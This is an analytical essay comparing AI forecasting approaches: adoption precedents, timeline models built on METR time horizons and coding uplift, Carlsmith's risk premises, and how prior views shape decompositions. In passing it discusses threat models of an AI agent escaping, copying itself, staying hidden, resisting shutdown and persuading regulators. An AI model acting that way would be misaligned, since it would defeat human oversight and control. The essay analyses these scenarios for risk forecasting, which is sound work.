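In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* team argues that the most aggressive adopters, not cautious institutions, will set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that organisations still use decades-old statistics to predict things like crime and child maltreatment, and that a tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In response, the team cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it.

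Narayanan and Kapoor object that figures like this mix mundane uses with risky ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but many uses were tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

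These statistics partly measure different things. The history of slow hospital purchasing is a poor precedent if B is "doctors consult AI", because a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. It is a much better precedent if B is "hospitals let AI decide on treatment", because lawsuits, professional codes and medical device regulation still apply. The second version of B matters more for forecasting catastrophe, at least if the danger comes from AI making decisions that nobody checks.

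Self-driving cars are also a disputed precedent. The *AI 2027* team points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars can't reflect a basic limit on how fast anything can learn. They think AI needed so long because it learns much less from each example, and they expect that to improve. The description of A is again incomplete. If the precedent shows how long it takes to make a reliable product out of AI that learns slowly, it doesn't apply to AI that learns quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that safety was the real constraint, since even a fast learner has to show it is safe on real roads before anyone lets it drive alone.

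These arguments reflect a disagreement about what to assume when evidence is lacking. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that established patterns of diffusion apply to AI unless there is specific evidence that they don't. The *AI 2027* team warns against relying on ordinary experience when there is a good argument that something unusual is happening. The team gives the example of early March 2020, when some people doubted that the new coronavirus would cause a disaster because very bad outcomes are rare, while others extrapolated its exponential growth. The example shows that a precedent can fail even when its supporters can't yet say which condition has changed. It doesn't show that people who extrapolate are usually right, and the team's reply also mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

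### What they agree on

In November 2025 members of both teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that it won't be normal if people develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply. A footnote adds that the *AI 2027* authors think AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

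When AI can do only some tasks, people move to the others, and the tasks AI can't do slow everything else down, as happened with earlier technologies. Those precedents stop applying with strong AGI, which could also do the tasks people move to and so would change how B responds to A.

Suppose a forecaster accepts this. Using the table's invented figures, and treating strong AGI and superintelligence as the same thing for simplicity, they might give AI a 60% chance of running the infrastructure if strong AGI arrives by 2033 and a 3.2% chance otherwise. If they think strong AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by then, the total is:

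0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.032 ≈ 0.089

Two thirds of that 9% comes from the 10% chance of strong AGI, to which the electrification precedent doesn't apply. If they instead put that chance at 40%, the total rises to about 26%. Better research on how factories adopted electricity would hardly change either figure, because both depend mostly on the probability of strong AGI. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen give median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

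Narayanan and Kapoor warn that seeking a middle ground between the two views may produce an inconsistent mixture. The calculation above avoids this because it applies one set of precedents in futures with strong AGI and the other set in futures without it. The 4% forecast is more open to their objection because it combined superintelligence with adoption at the pace of electrification. That forecaster would have to explain why superintelligent systems couldn't help people adopt them.

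The joint statement also shows a disagreement about where strong AGI belongs. In the *AI 2027* view, a company could develop it internally by automating AI research, so it is a possible output of A. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on its environment. In their view, nobody will create it in a laboratory just by making language models bigger, because building it will take long experience of the real world. That makes it partly a product of B, which is slow. A forecaster who lists "a laboratory builds strong AGI" as a single component has therefore taken a side in this dispute before giving any probability.

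### When feedback crosses a boundary

In a chain of components, the forecaster estimates A, then B given A, and nothing that happens in B can affect A. This doesn't hold when A is the invention of AI and B is its adoption. AI companies are among the first users of their own systems, and their use speeds up the invention of better AI, so part of B affects A.

Suppose that a certain system would take ten years to invent at today's pace of research, and that the economy would then take 30 years to adopt it (these numbers are made up). Now suppose the developers use their own AI, so that each year's worth of research makes the rest go 25% faster. The first year's worth takes 12 months, the next takes 9.6, and all ten take about four and a half years. The system arrives in less than half the time, but the total falls only from 40 years to 34.5, because adoption still takes 30.

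This arithmetic explains why Narayanan and Kapoor show little interest in recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that will make further improvements. The feedback greatly changes the date of invention, but they are mostly asking about adoption. If the improved systems also halved the time adoption takes, the total would be 19.5 years, and the electrification precedent would have failed. Whether that precedent applies therefore depends largely on whether the feedback also speeds up adoption outside the laboratories.

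A forecaster can keep the feedback inside one component by drawing the boundary between what happens inside AI companies and what happens outside them, rather than between invention and adoption. The companies' use of their own systems then belongs to component A. *AI 2027* does something similar when it names the AI companies, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most in its scenario. It argues that diffusion barriers are weak inside the companies, which face little regulation and are very good at using AI.

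But the team also describes ways the feedback would spread. Politicians and officials who rely on AI may let it influence how they regulate it, and a company with superintelligence could use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. These routes would change P(B|A) itself. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better technical design can remove such external obstacles. They point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

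Feedback inside a laboratory has bottlenecks too. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but they expect research as a whole to go only five times as fast, since people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and discuss the results. Even a fivefold speedup is large, because if coding took half of researchers' time and nothing else changed, making it 100 times faster would only about double the overall speed. For research to go five times as fast, either coding would have to take about 80% of researchers' time or they would have to reorganise their work around much faster coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect some reorganisation, such as projects that no longer alternate between writing code and running experiments.

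Factory owners also had to do this before electricity made their factories much more productive, so the electrification precedent may be somewhat relevant inside the laboratory too. It probably implies a much shorter delay there, because a software company can rearrange its work without moving any walls. But the example shows that the two decompositions can share precedents. Someone who follows *AI 2027* in dividing the future by research milestones can still ask how long organisations usually take to make good use of a new tool.

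### Where the boundaries have held

The clearest test would compare how heavily AI companies and everyone else use AI, and check whether the gap closes as AI improves. The two sides have cited figures from 2024 and 2025, when AI systems were much weaker than in late 2026.

Adoption figures show fast uptake of AI in some places and shallow uptake in most others. The *AI 2027* team cites Microsoft's chief executive, who said that AI was writing 30% of the company's code, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, whereas in the scenario the military didn't scale up its contracts until late 2026. In the wider economy, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to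 3.5% of all working hours.

This pattern fits a boundary between software developers and the rest of the economy, but it does little to settle which decomposition is better, because both sides expected AI to spread gradually before strong AGI. The military contracts slightly support the *AI 2027* team's view, since one of the scenario's key actors adopted AI earlier than the team had predicted. But a signed contract is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor call deployment than to what they call diffusion, and in the scenario, bureaucracy slows the military's use of AI after the money arrives.

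Evidence from 2026 could distinguish between the two views if it covered both the speed of AI research and the use of AI in other work. *AI 2027* says that by early 2026 its fictional company is making algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. A real company could compare its own speedup with that figure, and an economist could check whether the share of working hours that involve AI rises at a similar rate. If research speeds up a great deal while AI use in other work grows slowly, the boundary between the components still holds. If hospitals, banks and power companies start adopting new systems much faster than they adopted earlier software of similar quality, P(B|A) has changed.

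According to a commenter on the EA Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would show that developers could get from a new method to a useful product without years of work on each application, which would undermine the self-driving car as a precedent for the product stage. It would have less bearing on electrification as a precedent, because firms might still need years to reorganise around even an assistant that worked perfectly.

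### Precedents for the parts but not for the whole

In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no reference class for human extinction caused by AI. This seems to conflict with their use of electrification, self-driving cars and nuclear power as precedents when they forecast slow change. If AI is similar enough to these technologies to justify that forecast, the record of these technologies might also help to estimate the risk of extinction.

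The essay considers three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past cases, as car insurers do; calculating it from a reliable model, as one might in a game of chance; or offering a personal judgment and asking people to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first for AI because the proposed cases, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, are no help in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They reject the second because nobody has a good enough model of technological progress and government.

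That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade one another and still disagreed. AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph.

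A good track record can't show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Telling them apart with confidence would take about 100 million predictions under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk and still have an excellent record.

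Narayanan and Kapoor can still use precedents for parts of the question, as their own example of a well-founded estimate does. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate what a large one would do. Each part of that estimate has a sound basis, but they think at least one part of an AI estimate has none, and an estimate made by multiplying parts together is only as well-founded as the weakest part. They also accept that the past offers "qualitative insights", and they mostly use electrification this way.

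Narayanan and Kapoor's position is consistent, but it commits them to more than they admit. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by 2035 only if it was already running critical infrastructure without human approval. If the chance of AI having that role by then is 3.2% based on the history of technology, as in the table, then the risk of catastrophe is at most 3.2%, even if nobody has any idea how likely a loss of control would be after that. A precedent for one necessary component is therefore enough to set an upper limit on the overall risk. Narayanan and Kapoor don't calculate a limit, but when they call sudden economic effects "implausible", they are judging probability based on the same precedents.

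The ceiling applies only to catastrophes that depend on widespread adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that an AI agent might escape from an obscure user and copy itself, which wouldn't require any power company to buy it. They answer that organisations don't give a system important responsibilities until it has proved reliable with lesser ones, and that good security will limit what an escaped system can do. The first answer relies on the adoption precedent again, but an escaped system doesn't have to wait for anyone to give it responsibilities. The second may well be right, but it needs evidence about security, which the history of electrification doesn't provide.

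## How the structure of a timeline model shapes its result

Most of the components so far have been events with probabilities. Forecasters who estimate when powerful AI will arrive usually break down a quantity instead, such as the number of years until a milestone. They choose variables, write an equation relating them, and estimate each one. The variables and the equation together are a decomposition, and the forecaster could have chosen a different one.

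Suppose AI progress comes in doublings of some measure of ability. The simplest equation is:

years to the milestone = doublings still needed × years per doubling

A forecaster who is unsure of the two inputs can give each a range, draw thousands of random pairs from those ranges and plot the resulting dates. This accounts for parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of the inputs, but not for structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the equation itself. For example, all the simulated dates assume that every doubling takes equally long. If that assumption is wrong, every date contains the same mistake, even though a wide spread of dates can make the forecast look cautious.

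Timelines affect risk estimates because these estimates usually include a premise about when powerful AI will arrive. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. Raising that figure alone to 90% would increase his overall risk estimate from 5.1% to 7.1%. An earlier arrival can also make the premises that follow more likely, since people would have less time to learn how to build safe systems.

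### Counting years, researchers or computing power

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what a person should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew almost nothing about how AI works. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His imaginary forecaster goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and each year learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI.

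Davidson treats this effort as a series of trials. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the model assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each failure is a reason to think it is low. If the forecaster gave the first trial a 1 in X chance and has since seen n failures, the main version of the model gives this probability of success within the next m trials:

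m / (X + n + m − 1)

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession. With 64 failed years by 2020 and 16 more to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%. Davidson rejected this because it implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. Based on other ambitious technologies, he preferred an X of 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%.

But a trial doesn't have to be a year. Davidson tried three definitions, and each gave a different chance of AGI by 2036.

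| What counts as one trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop any one AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The size of a trial hardly matters. Counting months instead of years multiplies n and m by twelve, but if the forecaster also multiplies X by twelve, the answer is still about 4%. The choice of what to count does matter, because research effort and computing power have grown at different rates.

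For trials based on researchers, Davidson chose X so that the chance would still be 4% if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the average for American research as a whole. That growth rate gives about 4.2 trials a year. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, which gives about 10.5 trials a year. The faster rate implies more failures by 2020 (about 670 instead of 270), but also more trials from then until 2036 (about 170 instead of 70). X is about 1,270 in both cases, so the extra trials matter more than the extra failures, and the chance rises to 8%. If AI research had grown by 3% a year, the chance would have been about 3%.

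Using computing power gives a higher figure because it had become much cheaper and companies were spending much more on it. Davidson first got about 10%, and reached 15% mostly by giving half the weight to versions that start counting much later and so ignore most of the early failures. The result also depends on his guess of how much the largest project would spend on computing by 2036. In one version, guessing $100 million gives 7% and guessing $100 billion gives 13%.

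The definition of a trial can change a risk estimate about fourfold, even when assumptions about AI safety stay the same. Carlsmith's last five premises multiply to 7.9%, so using Davidson's central figures for the first premise would put the risk by 2036 at 0.3%, 0.6% or 1.2%, depending on the definition.

Davidson gave the three definitions equal weight and got about 8%. Averaging is a reasonable response to structural uncertainty, though he chose the weights by intuition. The inputs mattered about as much as the structure. When each trial is a calendar year, raising the first-trial probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases the result from 1.5% to 8.9%.

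Davidson also tried a version in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs. This raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% with one breakthrough to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, although the debate about long chains of premises might suggest it would fall. The chance rose because he had fixed the probability of AGI in the first 100 years of research at about 25%. Needing several breakthroughs makes success in the first few decades very unlikely, so more of that 25% falls in later decades. He assumed only that at least one breakthrough was still missing in 2020, so a forecaster who thought many were missing could get a lower figure.

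### Doublings that get shorter

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would build a superhuman coder, the first milestone in the *AI 2027* scenario. The estimate relied on what AI systems could do, which Davidson had deliberately ignored.

Their simpler method uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and checks which of them AI can do. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The forecast starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years, and Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. They then adjusted the resulting date for several other factors, including the help AI would give to AI research.

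Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. This builds some structural uncertainty into the simulation, but only among three equations.

The equation with shrinking doubling times has an odd property. If the first doubling takes a time t, the time for infinitely many doublings is:

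t + 0.9t + 0.81t + … = t / (1 − 0.9) = 10t

If t is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The next table compares this with constant doubling times, without the other adjustments. The last row uses an absurd starting point to test the equations.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
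|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 working months | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 working years | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years if doubling times are constant, but by only eight months if they shrink. The horizon needed also matters much less when doubling times shrink. Lifland's requirement is more than 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which makes a difference of 29 months with constant doubling times and eight months with shrinking ones.

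The result depends instead on the first doubling time and on the 10% reduction from each doubling time to the next, which the original simulations never varied. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and after 30 months if each took 15% less.

Lifland and Jurkovic also used a second method, which Lifland trusted more. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps. For example, Lifland allowed 6 months for AI to learn to work without automatic feedback and 5.5 months for a catch-all category of other gaps. His median date was August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch also used the second method, but they allowed about 18 months and 15 months for those two gaps,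 and their median was 2032. Changing the structure therefore moved Lifland's median by 16 months, while FutureSearch's inputs to the same structure gave a median more than three years later than his.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model that focused on the first method. The *AI 2027* team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied at length in December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

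One of titotal's objections was that the horizon becomes infinite on the same date wherever it starts, even at 15 nanoseconds. The team answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because they think the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, whatever the date. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, then the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years and reaching 15 minutes would take about 159 years, so the starting point would matter a lot. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that doubling times do shrink by 10%.

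The team gave two reasons for expecting the time horizon's doubling times to shrink. First, an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. Second, very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should improve at many long tasks at once. The team now thinks it should have given shrinking doubling times a probability of more than 45%.

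The first of these reasons depends on measuring tasks by how long people take. It also implies only that growth must speed up at some point, and the team concedes that growth could stay close to a constant doubling rate until shortly before then. Lifland's own intuitions don't fit a single percentage either. He estimated how much easier doublings would become as tasks got longer, without looking at what this implied for the equation. His estimates implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last when he compared tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks, but 30% less when he compared weeks with years. He kept the equation because he had found no better one that was equally simple.

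titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past badly. This was largely due to a bug. The model needed a figure for how much AI speeds up research at every point between the present, when the speedup was about 1.1 times, and the arrival of a superhuman coder, when Lifland expected it to be 8.5 times. Halfway through, the speedup should have been 1.87 times, but the code made it 3.06. The simulations could vary the 1.1 and the 8.5 as much as they liked without revealing this, because the mistake was in the formula connecting them. Fixing it moved the median date nine months later. The version with shrinking doubling times then fitted past horizons much better, which the team called luck, since it hadn't run this test before publishing.

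Models that fit past data similarly well can give very different forecasts. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data, and they matched it about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. The team agreed that many curves fit the data and lead to different conclusions.

titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong theoretical or empirical support. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some view of when AGI will arrive. Someone who goes to law school, for example, is betting that the degree will still be useful afterwards. Lifland's argument is a good reason to make an estimate, but not to choose one equation over another that fits just as well.

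### What moved the dates

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the first method's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change was structural and added about 13 months. In the original model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software permanently improved twice as fast. The revised model includes diminishing returns, since each further improvement takes more research. Letting the 10% vary added only about a month. With the bug fixed as well, the median was November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30%.

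In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, replaced the model. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the announcement, compares the old and new models using Lifland's median inputs. With shrinking doubling times, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project divides these five years roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay | Structure or inputs? |
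|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years | Mostly structure |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year | Structure |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year | Inputs |
| Other estimates, mainly about time horizons | 1 year | Inputs |

New data account for little of this. About 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. The AI Futures Project says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

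The new model still depended heavily on whether doubling times shrink. Its main milestone was an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. When Kokotajlo assumed constant doubling times, his date for this milestone moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent systems, the date was 2030. The structure and the inputs each moved the date by four or five years, so neither can be judged alone.

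Lifland's overall forecast in April 2025 was 2030, later than the median from either of the original model's methods, partly because he expected the model to have flaws he didn't know about. He later thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. In December he similarly moved the new model's result from late 2030 to mid-2032. Such adjustments are guesswork, but they allow for errors that don't show up in simulations using the same equation.

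The next change came mostly from data. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had improved its measurements and tested newer systems, and time horizons were still growing quickly. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. No measurement could settle that requirement, and he revised his judgement because a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

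### The August 2026 version

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the structure again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They were unhappy with relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs and people disagree strongly about whether doubling times shrink. So they added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

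A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, uplift would reach the required level in May 2028.

Because these doublings don't get shorter, the starting point matters. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, based on a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. Starting there would move the date to about spring 2030. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which would move the date to about September 2027, though employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. The required uplift matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median,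 adds less than four months.

Despite the new structure, the forecasts were only slightly earlier than in April. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, revenue and uplift, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for all three and they share the rest of the model, including how AI speeds up AI research. The update acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own inputs.

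Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in 2026, used the model to get a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the chances to 60% and 80%. As of late November, the August update was the latest timeline forecast the AI Futures Project listed.

The authors also clarified that their dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. They hadn't previously been clear about this, even among themselves. Anyone who uses one of these dates in a risk estimate therefore has to account separately for a possible slowdown. For example, a forecaster who took the probability for Carlsmith's first premise directly from this model would be treating a conditional probability as an unconditional one.

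## How a prior conclusion can enter, and how to test for it

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. A forecaster can choose components in the same way. Most people already have a rough answer in mind when they start dividing a question about AI into components, and they can often tell what a list of components will imply before they assign any numbers.

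### How it happens without bad faith

Suppose someone who thinks the risk is about 5% writes down a chain of steps, estimates a probability for each, and gets 30% overall. They suspect a mistake, look for a missing step and find one, because every chain leaves something out. Adding the step may be a real improvement, but they wouldn't have looked for it if the first chain had given 5%. If any one chain has a 25% chance of landing near 5% (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of five independent chains will do so is 76%. A reader who sees only that chain will think the analysis has confirmed the forecaster's hunch.

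A forecaster may also split the outcome they doubt into more steps than the outcome they expect. Someone sceptical about AI takeover tends to list everything an AI system would have to do, such as getting onto outside computers, staying hidden and surviving attempts to shut it down. If they give each of these three steps a 60% chance, the product is about 22%, though they might have said 40% if asked about the escape as a whole (these numbers are invented too). In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms blames the blogger's optimism on this kind of splitting. A pessimist can do the same by listing many things humanity has to get right.

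Finally, if a forecaster adjusts the inputs until different versions agree, as Carlsmith did, the agreement isn't an independent check on the choice of premises. His answers to each version, recorded before he reconciled them, would have been better evidence.

Carlsmith is also open about how general doubts got into his figures. His whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he expected such pictures usually to be wrong. On the other side, most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI. He tried to allow for such considerations in his probabilities, though only "hazily". That is reasonable, but his 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems may include some of his doubt about the argument as a whole. Readers can't separate the two, and even small allowances add up over six premises.

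### Forking paths in statistics

Statisticians have studied a similar problem. They usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that this probability depends on how the researcher would have analyzed different data.

Their example is a theory that Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. The researcher might find the pattern only among men and explain that men are more ideological, or find it only among women and explain that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would seem to confirm the theory, so there is more than one way for it to appear confirmed by chance.

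Gelman and Loken think most researchers run a single test but choose it after seeing the data. These researchers can truthfully tell critics that they ran only one analysis, but different data would have led them to a different, equally reasonable test. For example, one study linked men's arm size to their views on redistributing wealth, but its result for Americans became significant only after the researchers dropped two survey questions that they considered unreliable in the United States. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the test before seeing the data, and they make it worse if they run many tests and report the best.

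A forecaster's existing opinion can influence how they decompose an AI forecast, much as the data can influence a researcher's choice of significance test. The forecaster may truthfully say that they used only one decomposition, even though they would have used another if the first had given an answer they found absurd. The parallel is imperfect because choosing a significance test this way makes its stated error rate inaccurate, while a forecast of AI catastrophe has no stated error rate.

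In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) measured how much reasonable choices of analysis can change a result. A total of 61 analysts in 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates ranged from odds about a tenth lower for dark-skinned players to odds almost three times as high, and the median estimate was 1.31 times as high. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

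The analysts' prior beliefs didn't readily explain this spread. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that prior views did matter in another experiment, where 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had first said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Across 1,253 statistical models, teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support for welfare than teams that opposed it. Five decisions about research design accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

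This would be close to direct evidence that people choose methods to suit their conclusions, but it didn't hold up well. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl replied in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that Borjas and Breznau had coded one variable in a way that excluded four teams whose results contradicted the theory. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a summary of the dispute, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis and found the effect only in the original and two close variants.

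In these experiments, competent people got very different answers from the same data, but there was little evidence that they did so because of what they hoped to find. Such hopes could have a stronger effect in AI forecasting, where there are fewer data to constrain forecasters and many have already stated their views in public, but nobody has measured the effect there.

### How much the choice explains

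Twelve reviewers put figures on Carlsmith's argument, and their figures differed widely even though they used the same components. This suggests that the choice of components isn't the main reason people disagree about AI risk. The table shows the percentages given by Carlsmith and by the ten reviewers who gave a specific figure for at least five of the six premises. The last column is each person's overall estimate, which didn't have to match the product of their premise figures.

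| Reviewer | APS systems feasible | Strong incentives | Safe systems much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Humanity loses power | Existential catastrophe | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 1.7 | 2 |
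| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 | 65 |

Even without Thorstad, the highest product is more than 100 times the lowest. The other two reviewers were Soares, who used three premises, and a second anonymous reviewer, who mostly gave upper or lower limits instead of specific figures and put the overall risk below 0.001%.

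Carlsmith's own uncertainty covers much of the same range. Low estimates for all six premises gave him about 1%, and high ones about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he was thinking about. Six probabilities multiply to 1% if their geometric mean is 46%, to 5% if it is 61%, and to 40% if it is 86%. Someone with a conclusion in mind could therefore reach any of these totals without giving any figure that sounded extreme.

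The clearest comparison between changing the forecaster and changing the structure of the argument comes from Carlsmith and Soares. On the same three premises, Carlsmith gets about 5% and Soares about 77%, while Soares's results for the three-premise and six-premise versions differ by only eight percentage points. Replacing Carlsmith's answers with Soares's multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 70, while going from Soares's six-premise version to his three-premise version multiplies them by about 1.5.

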